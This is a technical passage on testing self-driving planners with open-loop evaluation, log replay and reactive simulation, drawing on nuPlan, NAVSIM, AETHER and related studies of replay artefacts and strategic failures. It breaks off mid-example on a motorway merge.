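# Log Replay and Reactive Simulation in the Validation of Self-Driving Policies

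## Three ways to test a driving policy on recorded traffic

A driving policy, also called a planner, is software that takes in the traffic scene at a given moment and decides how a self-driving vehicle should move next. Three methods test a policy without putting the vehicle on a road. All three use logs, which are recordings of real drives that include the motion of the recording vehicle and of the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around it. The oldest method, open-loop evaluation, compares the path the policy proposes with the path the human driver took, without letting the policy drive. In log replay and reactive simulation, the policy drives a simulated vehicle, called the ego vehicle. The other road users repeat their recorded motion in log replay, whatever the ego vehicle does, while in reactive simulation they respond to it.

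Developers also test on public roads, but serious crashes are so rare that they cannot establish whether a policy is safe from road miles alone. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, estimated that self-driving vehicles would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. It found that even under aggressive testing assumptions, the fleets of the time would have needed tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive that far. By then, developers would have replaced the software many times. With a log, they can test every new version of a policy on the same fifteen seconds of difficult traffic as soon as it is ready, without putting anyone at risk.

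### One simulation tick

All three methods are available in nuPlan, a public dataset and simulator from the robotaxi developer Motional that much of the research on planner testing uses. The dataset contains 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and software afterwards labelled the position of each detected road user and the state of the traffic lights (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024, *Towards learning-based planning*). nuPlan divides the recordings into scenarios of up to 15 seconds, such as a lane change or a left turn, and simulates them in ticks of 0.1 seconds. According to the developers' manual for nuPlan (2023), the planner receives the current scene and up to two seconds of the past at every tick, including its own position and route, the other road users and the map. It then has one second of computing time to return a path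 for the next eight seconds.

Suppose the human driver in the log stayed behind a slow van, but the policy under test outputs a plan to pull out to the left, where another car is approaching from behind.

In open-loop evaluation, the simulator stores this proposal but does not act on it. It moves the ego vehicle to where the human driver was 0.1 seconds later, and moves all other road users to their logged positions too. At the next tick, and at every tick after that, the policy is still behind the van, in a position it did not choose. As *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) puts it, such a test "never confronts the model with the consequences of its own actions".

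In log replay, the simulator acts on the policy's proposed path. A controller turns the path into steering and acceleration, and a simplified model of a car's motion calculates where the ego vehicle will be 0.1 seconds later. nuPlan prescribes this step partly to stop entrants from cheating with paths that no real car could drive. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten et al., 2023) points out that the controller uses only the first two seconds of the eight-second path, which matters for the scores below. All other road users move to their next recorded positions. After a few dozen ticks, the ego vehicle is in the left lane, and the car behind it drives exactly as it did in the recording, when the lane ahead of it was empty.

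Reactive simulation treats the ego vehicle in the same way, but a traffic model now moves the other vehicles. nuPlan's standard traffic model is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car ahead and their difference in speed. The car behind therefore brakes once the ego vehicle is in its path. nuPlan still replays pedestrians and cyclists from the log because, as Karnchanachari and colleagues explain, their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model. The "reactive" mode is therefore only partly reactive, and a policy that forces its way past pedestrians at a crossing gets no response from them in either closed-loop mode.

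| Mode in nuPlan | What moves the ego vehicle | What moves other vehicles | What moves pedestrians and cyclists | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop evaluation | the log | the log | the log | open-loop score |
| Log replay | the policy, through a controller | the log | the log | non-reactive closed-loop score |
| Reactive simulation | the policy, through a controller | IDM | the log | reactive closed-loop score |

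A simulation is closed-loop if the policy's actions change what the policy faces next. Log replay is thus closed-loop for the ego vehicle and open-loop for everyone else, which often confuses people who work in the field. Motional's *International Teams Advance AV Research in 2023 nuPlan Challenge* (2023) describes the other road users as replayed "in open-loop" within a challenge called closed-loop, which is correct but easy to misread. *MIXSIM*, a paper from the self-driving company Waabi, uses "non-reactive open-loop replay" for a test in which the vehicle cannot carry out its own actions either. In *NAVSIM*, a benchmark for policies that drive from camera images, "non-reactive" means that policy and environment do not influence each other. Anyone judging a validation can therefore learn very little from the label on a test result, and has to find out what moved the ego vehicle and, separately,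 what moved the others.

### Object-level and sensor-level simulation

Simulators also differ in the input they give the policy. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes object-level simulators, which only update the state of the scene, such as each road user's position and speed, from sensor-level simulators, which render the camera, lidar or radar data that a vehicle would receive. nuPlan's planner tests are object-level. They are fast enough to cover thousands of scenarios, but they give the planner a clean list of objects. Dauner and colleagues note that their simulations contain no misdetections, map errors or errors in the vehicle's estimate of its own position. A good score in such a test is therefore not evidence that the vehicle would detect other road users.

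An end-to-end policy turns sensor data directly into a path, so it needs rendered images to drive in a simulator. For years CARLA, an open-source simulator built on a game engine, supplied them. *LaWanle* (2026) excludes CARLA's benchmarks from its comparison, arguing that their game-engine images and few scripted scenes let a policy overfit to the simulator. Newer simulators reconstruct real streets from logs and render the view from wherever the policy has driven.

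The images in these reconstructions come from real streets, but the traffic does not necessarily behave realistically. *Lao Siji* (2026) tests driving models at ten ticks a second in AlpaSim, one of the reconstruction-based simulators, and the other road users replay the log. A sensor-level test can therefore be a log replay, because how the traffic behaves is chosen separately from what the policy sees.

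### How nuPlan turns a drive into a score

nuPlan scores a planner between 0 and 1 in each of the three modes, and researchers usually multiply the score by 100. The open-loop score measures how closely the planner's proposed paths match the human driver's, in position and heading, over the next three, five and eight seconds. A scenario scores zero if more than 30 per cent of the proposed paths stray too far from the human's (by more than 8 metres at five seconds, for instance).

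The two closed-loop scores share one formula, so any difference between them comes from the traffic. Four multipliers stand in front of a weighted average:

scenario score = (collision × drivable area × driving direction × minimum progress) × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) / 16

Dauner and colleagues define the terms in their supplementary material. The collision multiplier is 0 if the ego vehicle causes a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, 0.5 if it hits a static object such as a traffic cone, and 1 otherwise. Leaving the drivable area gives a multiplier of 0, as does covering less than a fifth of the human's distance. Driving against oncoming traffic gives 0.5 after two metres and 0 after six. In the weighted part, time to collision scores 1 if the ego vehicle is never within 0.95 seconds of hitting something, assuming everyone holds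 speed and direction, and 0 otherwise. Progress is the distance along the route as a share of the human's distance, and comfort depends on limits for acceleration, jerk and similar quantities.

A planner might keep a safe time to collision, cover 90 per cent of the human's distance and respect the speed limit, but brake too harshly to pass on comfort. It would score (5 + 4.5 + 4 + 0) / 16, or 0.84. If it also drove three metres along an oncoming lane, its score would halve to 0.42. If its front bumper touched a moving car once, its score would be zero, however well it drove for the rest of the fifteen seconds.

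Because so much depends on one multiplier, the rule for assigning fault in a collision matters a great deal. nuPlan counts a collision against the planner if the ego vehicle runs into a stationary road user or object, hits a moving one with its front, or makes contact at its side while in an intersection or straddling lanes. A collision does not count if a replayed car hits the ego vehicle from behind. Dauner and colleagues explain that the rule is restricted in this way because most of the other road users cannot react.

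The final score is an average over scenarios, so a planner can score 90 by driving every scenario slightly imperfectly or by driving nine out of ten without a flaw and crashing in the tenth. A validator therefore needs the collision count as well as the score. It is also unrealistic to expect a score of 100. When Dauner and colleagues fed the human driver's path through the controller, it scored 94 in log replay, in part because the controller sometimes drifted off the path.

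### Why open-loop scores lost their standing

Open-loop evaluation takes little compute, is repeatable and needs no simulated vehicle. Most early work on learned planners relied on it, though doubts about it arose early. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer from camera images, measured how well each predicted an expert driver's steering, and then let them drive in CARLA. Among the better half of the models, the correlation between prediction error and the share of completed trips had a magnitude of only 0.39. Of two models with similar prediction error, one completed most of its trips, while the other crashed in every one, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A mistake that lasts a second barely changes an average over thousands of images. The correlation rose to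 0.77 when the test images included views from side-facing cameras. Codevilla and colleagues concluded that a policy must also handle situations away from the expert's path, which ordinary logs rarely contain.

Dauner and colleagues reported harsher results on nuPlan five years later. They compared two very simple planners. PDM-Open is a small neural network that receives only the centreline of the route and the recent motion of the ego vehicle, so it has no information about other road users. The other planner applies the IDM formula to the ego vehicle and follows the centre of a lane.

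| Planner | Open-loop score | Score in log replay |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 |
| IDM | 38 | 76 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of the planners compared, although it received no information about other traffic. In closed loop, Dauner and colleagues show a scenario in which, after half a second of simulation, it extrapolates its own small errors and eventually veers off the road. This cannot happen in open-loop evaluation, which resets the ego vehicle to the human driver's path at every tick. In the same scenario, IDM stayed safely on the road but chose a different lane from the human driver. Open-loop scoring counts this as an error, even though the choice was legitimate.

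Two further experiments in the paper suggest that the mismatch between open-loop and replay scores is not specific to the two planners compared. Cutting IDM's maximum acceleration to a tenth of its original value raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 but lowered its replay score from 76 to 66. The other experiment added a learned correction to a rule-based planner, changing only the later part of the path, which the controller does not use, and leaving the first two seconds alone. This doubled the planner's open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how it drove. A preliminary version of this hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which ranked entries by the average of the three scores, so open-loop accuracy counted for a third of the result.

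More recent work qualifies this conclusion without overturning it. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for policies with both an open-loop score and a score in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA with traffic that reacts. For seven policies, the distance from the human's path had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score. Larger errors went with worse driving, as expected, but the correlation is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and seven policies are too few to rule out a moderate link. NAVSIM also evaluates a single proposed path, four seconds long, but scores it on whether it would hit anything, leave the road or make progress. Its score tracked Bench2Drive's much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight policies.

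SafeDrive had the best collision record of any policy in NAVSIM, but it ranked third there overall and only fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving. But they also report that the scoring protocol behind these figures measures slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit, so the cause is less clear than they suggest.

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) accepts scores like NAVSIM's as proxy evidence but not as a substitute for closed-loop interaction. Similarly, the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators, useful for measuring how well a model fits logged paths or human preferences. Practice on nuPlan has moved in the same direction. When Hagedorn and colleagues compared 14 planners in 2025, they reported open-loop scores for reference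 only and drew their conclusions from the closed-loop scores.

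## Running a log replay and reading its collisions

nuPlan makes most of the decisions in a log replay for its users. It supplies the scenarios, the moment at which the policy takes over and the rule that assigns fault. Developers who replay logs from their own fleets have to make these decisions themselves, and anyone judging the result needs to know what they decided. The work usually runs in the same order. The tester chooses a log and a handover moment, lets the policy drive, measures how far the ego vehicle drifts from the recorded path, classifies the collisions and decides which results to keep. Classifying the collisions is the hardest part, because many of them happen only because the replayed cars cannot brake.

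### Choosing the log and the handover moment

Most recorded driving is too easy to test a policy well. In *NAVSIM*, a policy that only holds its speed and heading scores 79 out of 100 on unfiltered driving from nuPlan's recordings, while the human drivers score 91. NAVSIM therefore drops every scene in which this policy scores above 80. It also drops scenes in which the human scores below 80, which removes bad labels, such as a misplaced outline around a parked car. On the remaining scenes, the policy scores 22 and the human scores 95.

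Testers can apply both filters to their own logs. Checking the human driver's path is worthwhile even for a single hand-picked log. If that path collides with something when the simulator carries it out, the labels or the simulator must be wrong, and the policy's collisions in that log cannot count against the policy.

The ego vehicle follows the log until the handover, which gives the policy some history to work from. An early handover lets the policy make its own approach to the event of interest, but it also gives drift more time to build up. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road ten seconds into a log. A policy that takes over at the start and drives 1.5 m/s slower than the human will be 15 metres short of the human's position at that moment. The pedestrian still steps out at the logged time, so the extra distance turns a hard test into an easy one. With a handover at six seconds,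 the difference is only 6 metres.

One run per log is rarely enough, because a small change in the starting state can decide whether two vehicles collide. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran every scene three times for each policy. The first run started from the logged state, and the other two added random shifts of up to 0.3 metres sideways, 1 m/s in speed and just under two degrees in heading.

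### Drift and the follower that cannot brake

Drift is the difference between where the ego vehicle is and where the recording vehicle was at the same moment. It can be sideways, when the policy chooses another line or lane, or along the path, when the policy is early or late. A late policy can cause a collision even if it has no sideways drift.

Suppose that the human in the log drives at 10 m/s and another car follows 12 metres behind at the same speed. The policy drives the same stretch at 8.5 m/s, which may be a perfectly good choice. The car behind repeats its recording and carries on at 10 m/s, so the gap shrinks by 1.5 metres every second:

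time to collision = gap / speed difference = 12 / 1.5 = 8 seconds

A nuPlan scenario can last 15 seconds, which is more than enough time for the replayed car to hit the back of the ego vehicle. This collision is a replay artefact, an event that occurs only because replayed road users cannot respond. A real driver could have avoided it with almost no effort. After a reaction time of one second, 10.5 metres of the gap remain. Losing 1.5 m/s of closing speed over that distance takes a deceleration of 1.5² / (2 × 10.5), or about 0.1 m/s², and lifting off the accelerator would normally slow the car more than that.

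Suppose the policy from the previous section pulls out from behind a slow van and enters the left lane 12 metres ahead of a car that is 8 m/s faster. After one second of reaction time, 4 metres remain, and the driver would need to brake at 8² / (2 × 4), or 8 m/s², an emergency stop at the limit of what most cars can do. In a log replay, the two cases look alike because in both a replayed car hits the ego vehicle from behind. A tester can tell them apart by using the positions and speeds in the simulation to calculate the deceleration the follower would have needed. For comparison, Li and colleagues set the comfortable deceleration in their traffic model to 3 m/s².

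The calculation shows what a driver could have done, but whether drivers would have braked depends on their response function. A replay contains no information about that function, for reasons given in the next section.

### What fault rules miss

Benchmarks sort collisions with a fixed rule because there are thousands of them, too many to inspect by hand. Li and colleagues count a collision against the ego vehicle unless it is stationary or a faster vehicle hits it from behind. nuPlan's rule, described above, is more lenient about contact at the side. Both rules correctly excuse the ego vehicle in the slow-driving example, but they would also excuse it for cutting in if it had finished changing lanes when the other car struck it.

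Rules of this kind can also count an artefact of the replay against the policy. Suppose the ego vehicle reaches a junction two seconds later than the human did. A crossing car that passed safely behind the human's car in the recording now strikes the ego vehicle in the side. Both rules count this collision against the policy, although a real driver might have seen the ego vehicle and slowed down. It is also possible that the policy failed to give way. To tell which explanation is right, a tester has to check who had priority and whether the other driver had time to respond.

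The choice of rule even affects which sensors appear useful. *NAVSIM* also doesn't count rear-end collisions against the policy, and a policy with only forward-facing cameras scored 83.8 there, while two policies with cameras on all sides scored 83.4 and 84.0. A policy loses very little under this rule by having no view behind it, and the paper suggests the rule as a likely reason for the similar scores.

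### The same episodes with and without reactions

Rerunning the same episodes with traffic that responds can show how many replay collisions are artefacts. Li and colleagues at Tongji University did this with AETHER, their sensor-level simulator, on logs from the public nuScenes dataset. They tested four published end-to-end policies, UniAD, VAD, TransFuser and GaussianFusion, all unmodified.

Each episode lasted up to 12 seconds, and the policy replanned every quarter of a second. Each policy was assigned the same 165 episodes in log replay and reactive simulation, with three starts in each of 55 held-out scenes. Four of TransFuser's replays failed for technical reasons, which left 656 pairs of episodes across all policies. In reactive simulation, each car keeps to its recorded path and speed until the ego vehicle or another car blocks its way. The Intelligent Driver Model then makes it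 brake, and once the way is clear, it catches up with its recorded schedule. Pedestrians follow the log in both modes.

| Policy | Pairs | At fault, replay | At fault, reactive | Not at fault, replay | Not at fault, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 161 | 28 | 32 | 50 | 1 |
| UniAD | 165 | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
| GaussianFusion | 165 | 24 | 32 | 58 | 8 |
| VAD | 165 | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
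| All | 656 | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 |

The table counts episodes with a collision. Episodes with a not-at-fault collision fell from 195 to 9. In replay, 98 per cent of the not-at-fault collisions were rear-end collisions. Sudden braking by the policy explains few of them, since the ego vehicle had braked harder than 4 m/s² in the previous two seconds in only 6 per cent of cases. Most of them resemble the worked example. In one episode, UniAD drove more slowly than the human had, and the car behind ran into it after 5.75 seconds. In the reactive version, the same car braked and there was no collision.

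Li and colleagues have not tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving. The simulated cars always notice an obstacle on their path and can brake at up to 9 m/s², so they also avoid some collisions that a real driver might not. The drop from 195 to 9 is therefore closer to an upper limit on the number of artefacts than an estimate of it.

The at-fault result is much weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Li and colleagues write in the abstract that replay inflates collision rates "while under-counting collisions caused by the ego itself". At-fault episodes rose from 113 in replay to 139 in the reactive mode, with increases for all four policies. But the overall rise is 4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2 to +10, and the interval for each policy also includes zero. In the body of the paper, Li and colleagues describe the change as not significant.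 The reactive mode also adds up to six cars wherever fewer than five are moving within 40 metres of the ego vehicle, so the policies had more cars to hit, which could account for some of the rise.

Ending a replay episode at a rear-end collision could hide at-fault collisions, because the policy has no chance to make a mistake later. It is unclear how often this happened. According to the method description, any collision with a vehicle ends the episode, but an example configuration file in the supplement stops only for at-fault collisions. The reported percentages suggest that the runs followed the configuration file. Li and colleagues report that 39 to 47 per cent of replay episodes ended in a collision, depending on the policy. Adding the table's two replay columns gives 42 per cent for VAD (70 of 165) and 50 per cent for GaussianFusion (82 of 165). These sums fit the reported range only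 if a few episodes contain both kinds of collision and are counted in both columns, which requires an episode to continue after a rear-end collision.

Both modes ranked the four policies in the same order by overall score, although the differences between adjacent policies were too small to distinguish them. A developer who only wanted to pick the best of the four would have chosen the same policy in either mode. However, replay gave a very poor estimate of how often these policies crash. The two kinds of collision totalled 308 in replay and 148 in reactive simulation.

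In a further experiment on 20 of the scenes, Li and colleagues replaced all the recorded cars with three cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model. This changed whether a collision occurred in 52 per cent of UniAD's episodes and 45 per cent of TransFuser's, and UniAD's score rose from 0.44 to 0.59. Repeated runs of the unmodified simulator changed between 5 and 10 per cent of outcomes, so run-to-run variation does not explain the difference. But the experiment changed the number of cars as well as their behaviour, and with only three cars on the road there are fewer chances to crash, however those cars drive. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result as a bound on the effect of the traffic model.

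### Images that degrade away from the recorded path

In sensor-level simulation, drift also affects the policy's input. Views reconstructed from images taken along one path blur or develop holes as the ego vehicle moves away from that path. The policy may then hit a car because the simulator rendered the car poorly.

AETHER repairs its images with a neural network and marks each simulation step as trusted or untrusted. A step is trusted if the ego vehicle is within a set distance of the recorded path and its heading is within 10 degrees of the recorded route. To choose the distance limit for each policy, Li and colleagues measured how well the policy's own object detector worked at various distances to the side of the path. The limit is the distance up to which the detector keeps at least 90 per cent of its accuracy on the path. They set it at 3 metres for UniAD and 2 metres for VAD, whose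 detector kept 96 per cent at 2 metres but only 88 per cent at 3.

Over all episodes, 78 per cent of steps were trusted. In reactive traffic, 64 per cent of at-fault collisions happened in a trusted step, but only 51 per cent of VAD's did. Li and colleagues attribute the collisions in trusted steps to the policy and report the rest separately. The split depends on the heading limit, and a limit of 5 degrees lowers VAD's figure from 51 to 35 per cent.

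The label "trusted" overstates what the flag measures, because the flag compares rendered images away from the path with rendered images on the path, which are already worse than real ones. In a separate comparison on 17 scenes, UniAD's detection score was 0.38 on real images and 0.27 on AETHER's rendering of the same views. TransFuser and GaussianFusion have no detector that the method can use, so Li and colleagues applied UniAD's limit to them without calibration.

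More importantly for replay, the flag compares the ego vehicle with the recorded route regardless of when the recording vehicle was there. The slow ego vehicle in the worked example never leaves the recorded path, so every step up to the rear-end collision would count as trusted, although the traffic stopped being believable several seconds earlier. Testers therefore need to track sideways drift and heading to judge whether the images are reliable, and drift along the path to judge whether the traffic is.

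An experiment in *RECAST* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the images can matter. It tested a camera-based policy, GTRS-Dense, in nine reconstructed scenes where one other car was the only traffic. That car cut in, approached head-on or stood still facing the ego vehicle. In one set of runs, the simulator drew the car as reconstructed from the log, with distorted or missing surfaces on the sides that the log did not capture. In the other, it drew a complete model of the car that a neural network had generated from one logged image. The policy, the starting positions, the rule for the car's motion and the outline used to detect collisions were the same in both sets.

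Of 54 runs, 12 were free of collisions with the incomplete car and 34 with the complete one. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is 26 to 56 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues also tried two existing car generators in the same scenes, which gave 33 and 30 collision-free runs, so the benefit seems to come almost entirely from having a complete car rather than from their particular method. The effect is probably smaller in an ordinary log replay, because the other cars stay where the recording vehicle saw them and only the ego vehicle's viewpoint changes. Still, a tester who had seen only the runs with the incomplete car would have blamed the policy for many collisions that did not happen with the complete one.

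### Deciding which results to keep

A replay result is usable when the policy would not have changed how anyone in the scene behaved. Kerbs, barriers and parked cars would not have moved whatever the policy did. If the ego vehicle hits one of them or leaves the road, the result is still usable even after a long drift from the logged path, provided no replayed car forced the vehicle off its line and the images were good enough. The same holds for driving on an empty road, and for traffic on the far side of a central barrier.

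When other road users are close by, results are usable while the ego vehicle's drift from its logged position is small relative to the gaps around it. If the ego vehicle is 2 metres behind its logged position and the next car is 60 metres back, that car's driver would hardly have noticed. If the next car is only 8 metres back, the same drift shortens the gap by a quarter. It is sensible to use only the part of the episode before a real driver or pedestrian would have started to respond to the drift.

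Testers have to apply the cut to successes as well as failures. A policy that forces its way into a junction may get through without a collision because the recorded cars happened to leave a gap, and the replay would count as a pass. Testers should also report how much they discarded for each policy, because policies that lose different amounts are no longer judged on the same test. In AETHER, GaussianFusion left the trusted region in 68 per cent of its episodes and VAD in 35 per cent.

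Replay works best for regression testing, which checks whether a new version of the software does worse at something the old version could do. Both versions face identical traffic, so any difference in their driving comes from the software, as long as the simulator is repeatable. *NAVSIM* is deterministic, so a deterministic policy gets the same score every time. In AETHER, up to a tenth of outcomes changed between repeated runs, so a changed outcome counts as evidence only after several runs. Retraining a learned policy adds further variation. In a *NAVSIM* test, three copies of TransFuser that differed only in their training seed scored between 83.3 and 84.4, so a half-point difference between two versions may be due to the seed alone.

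Replay artefacts do not cancel out when two versions of a policy are compared. If the new version drives 1.5 m/s slower, it will have rear-end collisions that the old version never had, and will look worse even though it may be better. It is therefore best to start from the moment the two versions first behave differently. Until then, both have had the same effect on everyone around them. A tester can judge that first difference, such as the new version braking later for a stationary lorry, before drift distorts what follows.

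### Keeping drift small by design

NAVSIM limits drift by ending the test after a single four-second plan. The policy receives real camera images once, and the simulator then carries out the policy's plan while the other road users repeat the log. Because the policy receives no further images, the simulator doesn't have to render any. In the worked example, the ego vehicle would lose 6 metres in this time, so the car 12 metres behind would not reach it.

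*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* classifies the first version of NAVSIM as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based metrics because the policy gets no feedback during the replay.

The NAVSIM paper supports its design by comparing the NAVSIM score with nuPlan's closed-loop score for 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners. For every type of planner, the NAVSIM score correlated better with the closed-loop score than nuPlan's open-loop score did. Shortening the closed-loop runs from 15 seconds to 4 strengthened the correlation, as one would expect if drift and accumulating errors cause part of the mismatch. However, the closed-loop runs were themselves log replays by default, so agreement between the two scores cannot show that either predicts how a planner will behave among people who respond to it. Replacing the replayed cars with cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model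 changed the correlation very little, which is somewhat reassuring, although that model only makes cars follow and brake within their lanes.

The rank correlation of 0.90 with Bench2Drive that Wang and colleagues found was for NAVSIM's overall score. For the collision component, it was only 0.45, against 0.83 for the progress component. All eight policies scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, so there was little variation to correlate, and none of these correlations is precise with only eight policies. Still, the strong overall correlation is little evidence that NAVSIM can predict which policies will crash.

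*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version of NAVSIM, which keeps the short runs but adds a test of recovery. The policy first makes a four-second plan from real images, as before, and then makes further four-second plans from places where it might have ended up. The developers rendered the views from these places in advance, every 0.5 metres up to 2 metres to either side of the human driver's position, and every 5 metres along the road. The 2-metre limit is within the range that AETHER's measurements later supported for VAD.

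The scores from the second stage count more if the starting point lies close to where the first plan ended. Each has the weight

w = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance between the two points and σ² is 0.1 by default. With distances in metres, a starting point half a metre away has a weight of 0.29, and one a full metre away has a weight of 0.007. The benchmark scales the weights so that they add up to 1, averages the second-stage scores with them and multiplies the result by the first-stage score. A policy that scores 0.9 in the first stage and 0.6 in the second ends up with 0.54.

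Each scene requires 13 plans on average, compared with 80 for eight seconds of ordinary closed-loop simulation, and the plans can be computed in parallel. Preparing a scene takes one to two hours of computing but is done only once. Across 83 planners, Cao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. This raises the variance explained from about 70 to 80 per cent.

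In pseudo-simulation, the Intelligent Driver Model moves the other vehicles in both stages and only pedestrians and other non-vehicles repeat the log, so it is no longer a pure log replay. Part of its agreement with nuPlan may therefore come from the simple traffic model they share. Cao and colleagues do not claim that it correlates with driving on real roads.

The second stage reveals a weakness that testing a single plan would miss. One camera-based policy scored 61 on rendered images from the recorded path and 44 on images from the shifted positions, although its perception was almost equally accurate on both. AETHER gave a similar result for UniAD, whose score fell by half when it started 3 metres off the path, even though it still detected objects about as well. In both cases, the policy seems to have had trouble driving from an unfamiliar position, in addition to any trouble it had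 with the images.

### Why some developers prefer replay for training

The rigidity that makes replay misleading as a test can be useful in training. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network by letting it drive in log replays and rewarding it for staying close to the human driver's position and speed. The speed part of the reward is exp(−difference / 4), so driving 1.5 m/s slower than the human earns 0.69 of that part's maximum.

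This reward makes sense only if the human's path remains a good response to the situation, and in a reactive simulation it may not. If the policy brakes early, a car waiting in a side road may pull out in front of it. That car stayed put in the recorded drive, so the recorded path now leads into it. Replayed traffic doesn't react to the policy, so the recorded path stays free of collisions however badly the policy drives and can serve as a target at every step.

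Canevaro and colleagues recognise that this works only near the recorded path, and they end a training run when the ego vehicle leaves the road, overlaps with another road user or differs too much in speed from the human driver. Removing the speed condition lowered the finished policy's score in log replay from 90.4 to 86.9, and removing the collision condition lowered it to 80.1.

However, the speed condition only limits driving too fast. It ends a run if the ego vehicle's speed differs from the human's by more than 100 per cent, and a car moving forwards can only exceed that limit by driving more than twice as fast as the human. A policy that drives slowly or stops stays within the limit until a replayed car hits it from behind, which ends the run with a penalty. Training may therefore teach the policy to keep up with the recording to avoid collisions that a real driver behind it would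 have prevented. The policy still did fairly well in traffic that responds, scoring 86.5 on the same scenarios with cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model.

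## Why log replay cannot reveal strategic failures

Strategic failures are faults in a driving policy that cause harm only through how other road users respond, or fail to respond, to it. For example, a policy might pull into a gap that is safe only if the car behind slows down, or hesitate so long at a junction that the drivers behind lose patience and overtake.

From the outside, a crash caused by a strategic failure can look like one caused by a perception error or poor vehicle control. Suppose the ego vehicle moves into another lane and a car there hits it from behind. The policy may have failed to detect that car, which is a perception error. It may have planned to stay in its own lane while the vehicle drifted over the line, which is poor control. Or it may have detected the car, moved exactly as planned and relied on the other driver to brake. Only this last fault is strategic. Perfect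 sensors and control would not remove it, but it would be harmless if the other driver braked.

Log replay cannot expose strategic failures, because a log records only how each driver responded to the way the recording car was driven. It can still expose faults in perception and control, because a policy has to detect replayed cars and steer around them as it would any others.

### One point on the response function

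Let *e* stand for everything the ego vehicle does in an episode that others could notice, including its path, its speed and its indicators. Let *a* stand for what the other road users do. The response function R connects the two:

a = R(e)

In the log, the human drove e₀ and the others did a₀ = R(e₀). The policy drives differently, say e₁. If S is the score, then

replay result = S(e₁, a₀)

road result = S(e₁, R(e₁))

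The two results agree if R(e₁) = a₀, which means that the others would have acted the same way. If they would have acted differently, the replay does not show how.

Cameras in two towns could record the same fifteen seconds of traffic even if the drivers respond differently when someone cuts in. Drivers in the first town brake, and drivers in the second speed up to close the gap, but nobody cuts in during the recording. A policy that cuts in will get the same replay result in both towns, though on the road it might merge smoothly in the first and crash in the second. More runs, sharper images or a better fault rule would not help the tester tell the towns apart, because they would change both replay results in the same way.

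This notation leaves out two features of real traffic that widen the gap between replay and real driving. People differ, so R is a probability distribution over responses, and a log records only one sample from it. The policy also responds to other road users, so on the road its own path would depart from e₁ as soon as somebody braked for it.

*ReactDrive* (2026) faced the same problem in evaluating a model that generates video of how traffic might respond to a given manoeuvre. The model's responses could not be checked against recordings, because nobody had driven those manoeuvres. The study therefore asked people to compare different models' videos for the same history and ego manoeuvre, without telling them which model had produced which.

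This matters mainly because other drivers react to a self-driving car. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argued that a car's actions affect what other drivers do "whether the car is aware of it or not", and built a planner that accounts for this. The planner models the human driver as choosing the best response to the self-driving car's plan, based on preferences inferred from example drives.

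Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, gives the derivation. If J is the robot car's reward, a small change in its plan changes the reward by

dJ/de = ∂J/∂e + (∂J/∂a) × (dR/de)

The first term is the direct effect of the change, such as reaching an exit sooner. The second is the effect of the other driver's response to the change. Strategic failures cause harm through this second term, which disappears in a log replay because nobody responds and dR/de is therefore zero.

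Ten licensed drivers tested the planner in a simple driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In one scenario, the planner received an extra reward for slowing the human down. It merged in front of the drivers, and they braked. In control drives without this reward, the drivers kept speeding up. Replaying one of those control drives against the merging robot car would show the human's car still speeding up behind it, even though the drivers braked when the robot car actually merged. In another scenario, the robot car backed up slightly at a junction, and significantly more drivers went first.

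This was a small study with one human driver at a time, and nobody could get hurt. It is good evidence that drivers respond, but weaker evidence of how much. Participants moved in the direction the planner's model predicted, though they did not match the prediction closely.

### One merge, three responses

In the log of a motorway merge, the human driver waits on the slip road for car B to pass, and B holds 25 m/s. The policy doesn't wait. It enters 10 metres ahead of B at 20 m/s and accelerates at 1 m/s². As long as B holds its speed, the gap after *t* seconds is

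gap = 10 − 5t + 0.5t²

In a log replay, B holds its speed. The gap reaches zero after 2.8 seconds, when B is still closing at 2.2 m/s, and the replay ends in a collision.

A real driver would have noticed and could respond after a reaction time of one second, when the gap is 5.5 metres and B is closing at 4 m/s. If B then brakes at 2 m/s² while the ego vehicle keeps accelerating at 1 m/s², the closing speed falls by 3 m/s every second. B gains another 4² / (2 × 3), or 2.7 metres, before the speeds match, so the gap never falls below 2.8 metres. But B's driver might instead take offence and accelerate at 1 m/s². Then the closing speed stays at 4 m/s, and the cars collide after 2.4 seconds, including the reaction time.

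The table adds a second version of the merge, in which the policy enters 13 metres ahead of B.

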